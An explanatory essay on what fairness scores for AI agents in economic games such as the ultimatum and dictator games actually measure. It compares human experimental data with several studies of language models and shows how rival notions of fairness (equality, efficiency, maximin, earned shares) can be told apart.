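# What Fairness Measures of AI Agents in Economic Games Capture

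## The games, the scores and the rival notions of fairness

In experimental economics, an economic game is a short decision problem with fixed rules in which one person's choice changes what another person earns. Economists and psychologists have used such games for decades to study how people divide money when nobody forces them to share. More recently, researchers have given the same games to AI agents by describing the rules to a large language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that responds to text with text) and recording its choices. They then compute a number from these choices and report it as the agent's fairness.

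Fairness in economic games concerns how payoffs are divided. Whether a system treats demographic groups alike is a separate subject with its own measures.

The number is hard to interpret because agents can arrive at it for different reasons. One agent may give half to avoid an unequal outcome, another because half is customary, and a third to avoid having a smaller offer rejected. Two agents that both try to divide fairly may also give different amounts because they follow different ideas of fairness. Identifying these cases requires knowing the rules of the games, what a purely selfish player would do in them, and what each idea of fairness requires.

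### Four games and their selfish players

The ultimatum game has two players and a sum of money to divide. One player, the proposer, names a division, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, both get the proposed amounts; if she rejects, both get nothing. Let *p* be the sum, *x* the amount the proposer keeps and *y* the amount he offers, so that *x* + *y* = *p*. Let *δ* be 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if she rejects. The proposer then gets *δx* and the responder gets *δy*.

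Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this of the other. With ten dollars to divide and one cent as the smallest unit, a responder who faces any offer of a cent or more earns more by accepting than by rejecting. A proposer who foresees this offers one cent and keeps $9.99. (At an offer of exactly zero she is indifferent, so selfishness does not settle what she does.)

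This argument relies on more than Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every possible division is a Nash equilibrium outcome. If the responder plans to reject anything below four dollars, the proposer's best reply is to offer exactly four, and the responder then loses nothing by having that plan. But a selfish responder would not carry it out, because she would accept even one dollar once it was offered. Game theorists therefore add a requirement called subgame perfection, under which every plan must still be the best choice when it has to be carried out. Only the smallest offers meet this requirement. A large offer alone is thus weak evidence against selfishness, since a selfish proposer who expects smaller offers to be rejected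 will make one. Rejecting a positive offer is harder to reconcile with selfishness, because the responder gives up money and gets none in return.

The dictator game removes the responder's veto. One player splits the sum, the other takes what comes, and a selfish dictator gives nothing.

In the third-party punishment game, an observer watches one player divide tokens with another. The split doesn't affect the observer's earnings, but she can spend her own tokens to reduce the divider's. She might, for example, hold 50 tokens and take three from the divider for each one she spends. A selfish observer spends nothing, because punishing only lowers her own earnings, and a selfish divider who expects this keeps everything.

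The spectator divides money between two other people, and her own payoff stays the same whatever she does. The design is useful because financial self-interest can't explain her choice, though habit or a guess at what the experimenter wants to see still might.

Each role yields its own fairness score.

| Role | Selfish prediction | Number that researchers can report as fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum proposer | Offer the smallest positive amount | Share offered |
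| Ultimatum responder | Accept any positive offer | Rejection rate, or minimum acceptable offer |
| Dictator | Give nothing | Share given, or share kept |
| Third-party observer | Spend nothing | How often, or how much, the observer pays to punish |
| Spectator | None | How close the chosen division comes to a reference division, such as an equal one |

The responder's two scores, the rejection rate and the minimum acceptable offer, are not interchangeable. A rejection rate depends on the offers that happen to arrive. A responder who refuses anything under 30% has a rejection rate of zero if proposers offer her 40% and 50%, and of 100% if they offer her 10% and 20%, although her disposition is the same in both cases. Asking directly for the minimum acceptable offer avoids this problem, but assumes that someone who accepts 30% also accepts everything above it. Most people do, but Güth and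 Kocher note a small, recurring number of responders who turn down offers of more than half, which a single cutoff cannot record.

### What people do in the ultimatum game

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, in which participants divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. The figures here come from Falk's lecture notes, *Bargaining experiments*. Of 21 proposers new to the game, seven offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37%. A week later, when the proposers had some experience, only two of 21 offered half, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected five offers. Nobody in either round regularly played close to the selfish prediction.

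Later experiments produced somewhat higher offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The most common offer is an even split, which Güth and Kocher call an extremely robust finding. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, but acceptance drops quickly towards zero once offers fall below a fifth. Falk tallied 875 offers from several studies and found that 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum and under 4% were below a fifth.

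Researchers will usually compare a new measure with the benchmark of "slightly over 40%, with 50% the most frequent". This benchmark needs some care because the 40.4% is an average of study averages, and Oosterbeek and colleagues regret that most papers give no information on the spread of offers. An average of 40% could mean that everyone offered 40%, or that four people in five offered half and the fifth offered nothing. Averages also vary widely between studies. The pool includes an average of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and one of 51% among 11 in Japan.

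The benchmark from Oosterbeek and colleagues leaves out every experiment in which no real money was at stake, but a language model always plays for imaginary money. People play differently when the money is imaginary. Falk reports a comparison by Forsythe and colleagues in which dictators gave clearly less than ultimatum proposers offered when the money was real. When the questions were only hypothetical, the difference disappeared. People's unpaid answers are arguably a closer comparison for a model's answers than the standard figures are.

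### Putting the games to a language model

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used a simple procedure. They told a model that it had ten dollars to distribute between itself and a person, explained what would happen if the person accepted or declined, and asked how much it proposed and why. The model had to state how much it would keep and how much it would give, and the researchers discarded answers that did not add up to the total. When the model was the responder, they asked for the lowest share it would accept. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether the other player was a human or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times on six models, starting a fresh conversation each time. Five of the models ran on an ordinary notebook computer.

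Average offers ran from 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Meta's small Llama 3.2, compared with 40.4% for people. Minimum acceptable shares ran from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 46.7% for a model from the French company Mistral. Llama 3.2 is much fairer than people if fairness is scored by the share offered, but less fair if it is scored by distance from an even split. Its average offer was about 18 points from even, while the human average was about 10 points away.

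Offers also vary with the size of the sum more than they should if they reflected a stable trait. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered Llama 3.2's offer by about 13 points and raised that of Google's Gemma 3 by about 6. In the human data, offers fall by less than 6 points in total from the smallest stake in the pool to the largest, measured against national income per head.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the dictator game, using ten neutral wordings of the instructions and ten repetitions of each, and scored the fraction the model kept. Most models centred on an even split, whereas human dictators give away about 28% on average. When models departed from an even split, they mostly gave more. Small changes of wording could also change how much they gave. Google's Gemini, for example, was far more generous with an amount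 in "BTC" than with the same amount in "Bitcoin". Einwiller and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the tendency towards an even split, including biases from training, the absence of any self-interest to overcome, and reliance on fairness as a safe answer, but say these are difficult to isolate.

### Four rules for a fair division

A fairness notion is a rule that picks one division as the fair one. If the rule is precise enough, researchers can predict what an agent that follows it will choose, then check the prediction.

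Suppose player A has 100 tokens and can pass any number *x* of them to player B. Each token passed is worth *m* to B, so A ends with 100 − *x* and B with *mx*. Suppose also that the players earned the tokens together, and that A contributed a fraction *c* of them.

The rule of equal payoffs requires 100 − *x* = *mx*, which gives *x* = 100/(1 + *m*). Economists often use a softer version, inequality aversion, in which a person gives up some payoff to narrow a gap but does not insist on closing it. Its formula appears with the tests of efficiency.

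A proportional split gives each player a share of the final total equal to their share of the contributions. If A contributed a fraction *c*, A must end with the same fraction of everything paid out, so 100 − *x* = *c*(100 − *x* + *mx*), and therefore *x* = 100(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*(*m* − 1)). When each player contributed half, the payoffs are equal for any value of *m*.

One kind of agent wants to maximize the sum of the two payoffs. Economists call this sum efficiency in these experiments, and it equals 100 + (*m* − 1)*x*. A should therefore pass everything if *m* is above 1 and nothing if *m* is below 1. If *m* is exactly 1, every choice gives the same total.

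Conformity to a convention means doing what is customary, whatever the payoffs. The most relevant custom here is "give half", so *x* = 50 regardless of *m* and *c*. Customs vary between populations, so Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, in *Social preferences across different populations*, count an offer as fair if it meets the local norm. Giving 30% looks greedy to recipients who expect half, and generous to recipients who expect a tenth. They estimate the norm from the average ultimatum offer in the same population, assuming that proposers correctly guess what responders will tolerate, and count a dictator as fair if he or she gives at least that much.

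### One pot, five answers

In a numerical example, A holds 100 tokens, each token passed is worth 1.5 to B, and A contributed 70% of the pot. An agent in A's position could do any of the following, with figures rounded to whole tokens.

| Rule the agent follows | Passes | A gets | B gets | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional shares | 22 | 78 | 33 | 111 | 44 |
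| Equal payoffs | 40 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| "Give half" | 50 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 25 |
| Greatest total | 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

If the fairness score is the share passed, the agent that maximises the total payoff ranks as the fairest. It sends tokens wherever they are worth most, which leaves A with nothing and B with 150, and it need not care about fairness between the two. The agent that equalises payoffs exactly comes third, behind one that follows a habit. The agent that respects A's larger contribution comes second to last and looks stingy.

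If the score is instead the gap between the two payoffs, the equalising agent now comes first, as intended, but the total-maximiser drops to the bottom, below the selfish agent. The proportional agent still does badly, with a gap of 44, although anyone who thinks people should get what they earned would call its division exactly right. Neither score is a mistake, but each assumes a particular notion of fairness, so an agent that holds a different one gets a low mark.

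The design of the game can at least make the rules easier to distinguish. Equal payoffs and "give half" are only ten tokens apart here, which is little if an agent's answers vary from one run to the next. With a multiplier of 3, equal payoffs require passing 25 tokens and proportional shares 12.5, while "give half" still requires 50. Some pairs of rules require the same amount whatever the multiplier. Maximin, the rule that the worst-off person's payoff should be as high as possible, also requires passing 40 in the example and 25 with the larger multiplier, because any move away from equal payoffs makes one of the two players poorer. Distinguishing maximin from a preference for equality requires a different set of options.

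The ordinary dictator game has neither complication, since a token is worth the same to either player and nobody contributed anything. Equal payoffs now require passing 50, and so does "give half". Proportional shares are strictly undefined without contributions, but Güth and Kocher suggest that people treat windfall money as if both players had contributed equally, which again gives 50. Every split adds up to 100, so an agent that wants the greatest total may pass 50 or any other number. Einwiller and colleagues find their models clustered at an even split, which fits all four rules, and repeating the same game cannot rule any of them out.

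The problem dates from the first experiments. In a part of the 1982 study that, according to Güth and Kocher, hardly anyone mentions, the proposer had to sort two stacks of coloured chips into two bundles. The chips had different values for the two players, and the responder chose which bundle to take. The proposer could reach equal earnings with or without wasting money, so his choice could show whether he wanted only equality or also wanted to avoid waste. Most later studies, including nearly all the early ones with language models, used a single sum to divide.

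### The order of the tests

The simplest missing ingredient is a multiplier. Tests that use one come first because they separate agents that choose equal payoffs from agents that choose the largest total. Tests that record what each player earned come second, because without that record an agent that respects earned shares looks the same as one that ignores them. An agent that passes both kinds of test may still be repeating textbook answers, so the third kind changes the familiar setting and checks whether the agent still gives half when equal payoffs require a different split.

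In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer, so a generous offer may reflect concern for the responder or fear of rejection. Comparing offers with those in the dictator game helps distinguish these motives. A responder may reject an offer because they dislike having less, resent the proposer's intention, or simply enjoy lowering someone's payoff. This last motive, spite, is clearest when people give up some of their own payoff to harm someone who already has less. Punishment by an uninvolved observer removes the personal grievance but leaves several other possible motives.

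All of these tests measure how much each party ends up with. People may also accept a lopsided result if the procedure was fair, and they may treat a machine differently from a person, so procedures and partners need separate tests. Negotiation over a contract or a price adds the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail, and formal bargaining solutions that often differ from an equal split. It also gives each side a reason to favour whichever notion of fairness gives it the most, which can prevent an agreement that both would have preferred to none. A builder needs all of these results to combine them into one measure and decide what claims a score on it supports.

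## Separating equality from efficiency

A multiplier can distinguish an agent that equalises payoffs from one that maximises their sum, but with two players it cannot distinguish equalising payoffs from maximising the lowest one (maximin). Adding a third person makes this possible, because the decider's payoff can stay fixed while the other two change, and the most equal option, the best option for the poorest person and the option with the largest total can all be different.

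With three people, though, the meaning of "most equal" is less obvious. Economists have proposed two definitions and a rival model that does not include equality.

### Three models of concern for other people's payoffs

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published their formula for inequality aversion in 1999. For person *i* in a group of *n* people with payoffs *x*, it is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *α* · Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0)/(*n* − 1) − *β* · Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)/(*n* − 1)

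where both sums run over all the other people *j*. The person starts with her own payoff and subtracts something for each person who is ahead of her and for each person who is behind her. The parameter *α* measures how much she minds being behind, and *β* how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *α* is at least as large as *β*, that neither is negative, and that *β* is below 1. If *β* were 1 or more, someone ahead of everybody else would be willing to throw money away just to shrink her lead.

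In the dictator game with a multiplier *m*, passing one token costs the dictator one token and narrows the gap by 1 + *m*. While she is ahead, passing is worthwhile if *β*(1 + *m*) is greater than 1. This means *β* has to exceed 0.5 for a one-for-one transfer, 0.4 for a multiplier of 1.5, and 0.25 for a multiplier of 3. A dictator above the threshold passes tokens until payoffs are equal, and one below it passes nothing. This linear formula can't produce a dictator who gives away 28%, although an average of 28% could come from a mixture of the two types.

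Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a different model in 2000, in which a person cares about her own payoff and her share of the total. For any given payoff, she is happiest when her share is exactly 1/*n*, and people differ in how much weight they put on the share. She does not care how the rest is divided among the others. Suppose she gets 10 and the other two get either 10 each or 18 and 2. Her share is a third both times, so she is indifferent between the two divisions, but under the Fehr–Schmidt formula the uneven one lowers her utility by 4*α* + 4*β*.

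The model that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002 contains no dislike of gaps. In its basic form,

*V*ᵢ = (1 − *λ*) · *x*ᵢ + *λ* · [*δ* · (lowest payoff) + (1 − *δ*) · (total payoff)]

The parameter *λ* is the weight a person puts on the group rather than herself, and *δ* divides that weight between the worst-off person and the total. *δ* = 1 is pure maximin and *δ* = 0 is pure efficiency. A fuller version also lets her respond to other people's intentions. The bracket counts each unit of the lowest payoff in full and each unit of anyone else's at 1 − *δ*, so at *δ* = 0.5 a dollar for the poorest person is worth two dollars for anybody else. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object to such combinations because the designer has no basis for choosing the weight. This is much less of a problem when *δ* is estimated from choices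 than when someone has to set it.

### A menu that separates the models

Suppose a decider always gets 10 and chooses one of three divisions.

| Option | Person 1 | Decider | Person 3 | Total | Lowest payoff | Decider's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 11 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 6 | 37.0% |
| Z | 18 | 10 | 7 | 35 | 7 | 28.6% |
| W | 22 | 10 | 5 | 37 | 5 | 27.0% |

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the decider subtracts 0.5*α* + 2*β* from her own payoff for Y, 4*α* + 1.5*β* for Z and 6*α* + 2.5*β* for W. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the three options are worth 8.75, 7.25 and 5.75, so she takes Y. Any decider whose *α* is at least as large as her *β* also takes Y. The Bolton–Ockenfels model predicts Y too, because her share is closest to a third there. A maximin agent takes Z, and one that maximizes the total payoff takes W. A Charness–Rabin decider takes Z if *δ* is above 0.5 and W if it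 is below, but never Y, since Z has both a higher total and a higher lowest payoff.

Choosing Y makes both of the other people poorer than they would be under Z in order to bring the rich one closer to oneself. Chen and Hooker argue that minimising inequality is not the same as maximising fairness because it gives no particular priority to the less advantaged, and Y is a case where the two differ. The other two people receive 17 between them under Y, 25 under Z and 27 under W, so a spiteful decider would also pick Y. A choice of Y therefore rules out maximin and efficiency as the motive, but not spite. A selfish decider is indifferent between all three options, so her choice may depend on their order, which the experimenter should shuffle.

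The prediction of Y also depends on how *α* compares with *β*, and the usual assumption that *α* is at least as large may be wrong. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose repeatedly between two divisions, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. They compared 526 possible formulas for the choices. In the one they selected, people minded being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. People predicting a stranger's choices expected the usual order. A modest reversal would not change the prediction for this menu, because Z beats Y only if *β* is more than seven times *α*. A builder can check any other menu by finding the ratio of *β* to *α* at which the predicted choice changes.

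### What economics students chose in Berlin

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reports the best-known human test of this kind. It begins with an example in which person 2 must choose between payoffs of (9, 8, 4) and (8, 8, 8). The second option is more equal, has a higher total and is better for the poorest person, so choosing it doesn't reveal which of these she cares about. If (11, 10, 9) is also available, only someone who dislikes inequality would still take (8, 8, 8).

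Their participants were 586 students in introductory economics courses at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each chose once among three ways to divide money between three people, as if in the role of person 2. The experimenters then randomly formed groups and assigned roles, and paid each group according to person 2's choice. In most of the 13 versions, person 2's payoff was the same in every option. The table gives six of them, with payoffs in German marks and the percentage of participants who chose each option.

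| Game | Greatest total | Middle | Smallest total | Fehr–Schmidt predicts | Maximin predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (8.2, 5.6, 4.6): 84% | (8.8, 5.6, 3.6): 10% | (9.4, 5.6, 2.6): 6% | Greatest total | Greatest total |
| E | (9.4, 6.4, 2.6): 40% | (8.4, 6.4, 3.2): 24% | (7.4, 6.4, 3.8): 37% | Smallest total | Smallest total |
| N | (16, 8, 5): 70% | (13, 8, 3): 27% | (10, 8, 1): 3% | Smallest total | Greatest total |
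| R | (11, 12, 2): 27% | (8, 12, 3): 20% | (5, 12, 4): 53% | Greatest total | Smallest total |
| P | (14, 4, 5): 60% | (11, 4, 6): 7% | (8, 4, 7): 33% | Smallest total | No prediction |
| Ey | (21, 9, 3): 40% | (17, 9, 4): 23% | (13, 9, 5): 37% | Smallest total | Smallest total |

In game F, every motive except Bolton–Ockenfels inequality aversion favours the same option, and 84% chose it. In game E, the option with the greatest total and the one best for the poorest person are at opposite ends of the range, and participants split almost evenly. Game N is the harshest test of inequality aversion because its most equal option by the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives both other people less than the alternatives do. One participant in 30 chose it. People also gave up money to avoid such an outcome: in a variant of N, the person choosing got 7 marks from the option with the greatest total and 9 from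 the one with the smallest, and 77% chose the greatest total.

Game P separates equality from efficiency most clearly, because person 2, who makes the choice, is the poorest under every option and maximin therefore doesn't favor any of them. In this game, 60% chose the option with the greatest total and a third chose the most equal one. Engelmann and Strobel note that this third may have been competitive rather than averse to inequality, since the most equal option also leaves the other two people with the least money.

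They then pooled the data and estimated how much each motive affected the choices. One more mark in the total multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.23, and one more mark for the poorest person multiplied them by 1.49. Neither part of the Fehr–Schmidt formula had a significant effect. But when they left the lowest payoff out of the estimate, the Fehr–Schmidt measure became highly significant, with an odds ratio of 1.35, because it picked up the effect of the missing motive. The same can happen in any estimate of an agent's inequality aversion that has no separate term for concern about the worst off.

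### The dispute over who took part

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, suspected that the result reflected the preferences of economics students more than those of people in general, because these students had chosen to study economics and had learned in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. They therefore repeated games P and Ey with economics and business students and with other people in Munich and Zurich. They told deciders their role in advance. Their results for game P were as follows.

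| Participants | Number | Greatest total | Middle | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (original) | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Other students, Zurich (first experiment) | 36 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

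The three groups of economics students agree closely with one another, as do the three other groups, but the two sets put the two main options in opposite order. Across all of Fehr and colleagues' participants, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the most equal option, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Political attitudes made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers.

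Fehr and colleagues also criticised the pooled estimate. Four of its variables (the total, the decider's own payoff, and the two parts of the Fehr–Schmidt measure) are linearly dependent, so the analyst has to drop at least one. Engelmann and Strobel dropped the decider's own payoff. If one drops the measure of being ahead instead, the total is no longer significant. The estimate also describes an average participant, but a third of the participants in game P chose the most equal option. A minority that dislikes inequality can change the outcome of a strategic game.

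The *American Economic Review* printed a comment by Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) and a reply by Engelmann and Strobel (2006) in the same issue, both under the title of the original article. The figures above make it fairly clear that many people choose equality over a greater total when they have to pick one, so inequality aversion is not merely maximin. But the proportion who do so in the same game ranges from 28% to 56% across groups of participants. A comparison of an AI agent with "human" choices in such a game should therefore specify which humans. An agent that chose the greatest total 58% of the time would be typical in a Munich economics lecture but rather unusual among law students.

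Estimates for language models also vary widely. Cook and colleagues find strong inequality aversion, while Abels and colleagues find inequality weights close to zero. These estimates may not measure the same thing if their equations include different motives or their data come from different menus.

### Criteria from the theory of fair division

Much of the recent work on AI agents uses a different vocabulary, from the mathematical theory of how to divide goods that people value differently. An inheritance is a typical case, since one heir may treasure a piano that another would sell. The main criteria are these:

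- **Envy-freeness.** Nobody values another person's bundle more than her own.
- **Proportionality.** Each of *n* people receives at least 1/*n* of the total value, by her own valuation.
- **Equitability.** Everyone values what she receives equally highly, or as nearly so as possible.
- **Maximin share.** Each person receives at least what she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into *n* bundles and then taking the worst one.

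In economic games, a proportional split rewards contributions, but in fair division "proportionality" means a 1/*n* share regardless of contributions. A maximin share is a minimum that each person can claim separately, whereas maximin compares people and helps the worst off.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with two people and three goods. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The maximin shares are 45 for person 1 and 40 for person 2.

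| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | Envy-freeness, maximin share |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equitability |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Maximin, maximin share |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | Greatest total, maximin share |

The first two divisions leave a good unused. No division of these goods is proportional, because each person would need two goods to reach 50 and there are only three. The perfectly equitable division has by far the lowest total, and it leaves person 1 preferring person 2's good. Calling an agent fair because it meets any one of these criteria leaves out most of what one would want to know.

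### Language models as planners

Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest division in ten problems of this kind, 100 times each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3. The problems came from an earlier study of people by Herreiner and Puppe, so the models' answers could be compared with human ones. The models were spectators with nothing to gain.

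People often chose equitable divisions, but the models hardly ever did unless the division was also envy-free. When the two criteria conflicted, the models often chose envy-freeness and accepted large inequalities. When there was also money to hand out, people used it to make the outcome more equal. Among the models, only GPT-4o did this, while the others favoured efficiency.

Some of this apparent difference in values may be a difference in the ability to find each division. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced envy-free divisions in 51% of its answers compared with 44% for people, tended to give each person a favourite item and throw away the rest if necessary. That shortcut often prevents envy, whereas finding an equitable division requires searching through many combinations. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet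 consistently picked the equitable one. A builder who wants to measure a preference should therefore offer a menu, or show separately that the agent can find each of the divisions it is supposed to be choosing between.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) has a model assign four workers to four tasks in each of 30 rounds on behalf of a company. A worker's pay depends only on the size of the task, but the company's revenue also depends on the worker's productivity, which runs from 1 to 19. Giving the big tasks to productive workers raises revenue and widens the differences in pay, while equal pay brings in about 30% less than the highest possible revenue. The instructions include both goals, high revenue and equal pay, and the model decides how to balance them.

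The score measures where the result falls between two extremes, the assignment with the highest revenue and the one with the most equal pay. Let *r* be the revenue gained over the equal-pay assignment and *g* the increase in the pay gap between the best-paid and worst-paid worker. Let *R* and *G* be the same quantities for the revenue-maximising assignment. The score is

(*rR* + *gG*)/(*R*² + *G*²)

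limited to the range from 0 (equality) to 1 (efficiency). Each model also gets a competency score, for how well it does when told to pursue only revenue or only equal pay, and a reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of its scores across runs.

Of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested, 15 scored below 0.35, which indicates a relative preference for equality. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and Claude 4.5 Opus 0.01. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.69. Every model except the old Gemini 1.5 Pro had a competency score above 0.9, so incompetence probably doesn't explain most of these results. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but its reliability score was only 0.65. Each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so the average hides the fact that it switched between two policies.

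A weakness of the formula is that it combines revenue and pay in raw units, although revenue is much the larger number. With the published settings, equal pay yields revenue of 72,000 and the maximum is roughly 103,000, so *R* is about 31,000. All four workers together earn only 7,200, so *G* cannot be larger than that. The score is therefore very nearly the fraction of the possible extra revenue that the model collected, and the pay gap barely affects it. Suppose a model confuses the task and pays the least and the most productive workers 2,800 each and the other two 800 each. Revenue is again 72,000, and the score is below 0.02, which would suggest a strong preference for equality despite a pay gap of 2,000. Models with high competency are less likely to make such mistakes. Dividing *r* by *R* and *g* by *G* before combining them would fix the problem.

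A low score may also reflect obedience to the prompt, which tells the model to minimise differences in pay, rather than a preference for equality. However, Fish and colleagues find some connection between the scores and behaviour elsewhere. Developers whose models lean more towards equality in this test also tend to have models that Americans rate as leaning more towards the Democratic Party. Fish and colleagues advise using the scores to rank models and not as absolute measures of preference, which seems right.

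### Judging one's own share

The planner has no stake in the outcome, whereas *Fair Like Us* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a share. In its scenario four pirates divide ten items, and the model, as one of them, is told what each item is worth to it and which items it gets. Some prompts then ask whether the share is acceptable. Others ask whether the model would like to swap with another pirate, and a refusal counts as a judgment that the share is fair. Each model received the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered, in the same order.

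The table shows how often each model's answer matched that of the particular person who answered the same question, and how often its most common answer matched the most common human answer. It also shows how often people and models rated a share as fair for each of the two kinds of question.

| | Agrees with the individual | Agrees with the most common answer | Fair, by "acceptable?" | Fair, by "swap?" |
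|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 67.4% | 81.9% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.8% | 81.7% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 73.5% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.9% | 68.3% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2% | 69.3% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 55.7% | 68.2% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 60.0% | 25% | 46% |

A coin toss would match a yes-or-no judgment half the time, so even the best of these models is not far above chance in predicting an individual. Larger models and better reasoners did no better, and the small Phi-4 scored highest. Agreement was highest for shares that were obviously tiny or obviously generous, where people also agree with each other. The second column makes the models look better because it compares them with the most common answer. If three out of four people accept a share and the model always accepts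 it, the model matches 75% of individuals but scores 100% in that column.

The models ranked the criteria much as people did, with envy-free shares first, but most accepted envy-free shares more often than people and everything else less often. We can't tell from the swap question whether the models care about envy-freeness as a principle, because selfishness predicts the same answer. A share is envy-free for the person receiving it if nobody else has a bundle she would rather have, so a purely selfish agent keeps such a share and swaps any other. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. On the swap questions, when the share wasn't envy-free, these models reasoned mostly about their own payoff in 65 to 97% of cases. When they could see only their own items and had to say whether the share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether they had received a quarter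 of the total value.

Some of the swap questions separate the motives, because the model also learns what its own bundle is worth to the other pirates. Every model made swaps that benefited both sides in more than 80% of the cases where one was available, while people did so in fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did. An agent that wanted the greatest total value would make such a swap whenever the other pirate gained more than the agent lost. The models' frequent mutually beneficial swaps are therefore weak evidence that they care about efficiency, since a self-interested agent would make the same swaps.

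## Separating equal shares from earned shares

Nobody had earned the money in Engelmann and Strobel's games or made the goods that Hosseini and Khanna asked language models to divide. An agent that prefers equal payoffs in such cases might still want a hard worker to receive more than an idle one. To find out, a researcher has to specify how much each player did to earn the money.

Most prompts leave out where the money came from. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, the dictator game begins with "You have" and a sum from $5 to $15, and the model chooses how many whole dollars to give away. Few people would dispute that an equal split of such a windfall is fair, so someone who believes in equal shares for everyone and someone who believes in pay by results would call the same amount fair.

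To separate equal shares from earned shares, experimenters add a production stage, in which the players earn the pot before anyone divides it. They let the players differ both in their choices and in circumstances they can't control, and record both.

### What each ideal requires

Suppose person 1 invests *q*₁ at a return of *a*₁ per unit, and person 2 invests *q*₂ at a return of *a*₂ per unit. Each chooses how much to invest, but the returns are assigned at random. Person 1 produces *a*₁*q*₁, person 2 produces *a*₂*q*₂, and the pot *X* is the sum. Three fairness ideals then give person 1 different shares of the pot.

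| Ideal | Differences it accepts | Person 1's fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | None | *X*/2 |
| Libertarian | All differences in what people produced | *a*₁*q*₁ |
| Liberal egalitarian | Only those that follow from choices | *X* · *q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂) |

If A invests 200 at a return of 4 and B invests 100 at a return of 2, A produces 800, B produces 200 and the pot is 1,000. An egalitarian divides it 500/500 and a libertarian 800/200. A liberal egalitarian ignores the returns and divides it in proportion to investment, 667/333.

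A fourth ideal, meritocracy, bases shares on performance but not luck. It has no single formula, because meritocrats can disagree about how much more the better performer should get. If returns are assigned at random, as they are here, a meritocrat would presumably ignore them and agree with the liberal egalitarian. The two disagree about talent. If two people each type for an hour and one is naturally twice as fast, a liberal egalitarian pays them equally because neither chose to do more, while a meritocrat pays the faster typist more.

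Even with a production stage, many situations fail to separate the ideals. The table shows A's fair share in five of them.

| A invests | B invests | Pot | Egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 4 | 100 at 4 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 at 2 | 100 at 2 | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 at 4 | 100 at 2 | 600 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 200 at 4 | 100 at 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 667 |
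| 100 at 4 | 200 at 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 267 |

In the last row, an egalitarian and a libertarian agree on the split because A's higher return exactly offsets A's smaller investment. The row is easy to mistake for a strong test because investments and returns both differ.

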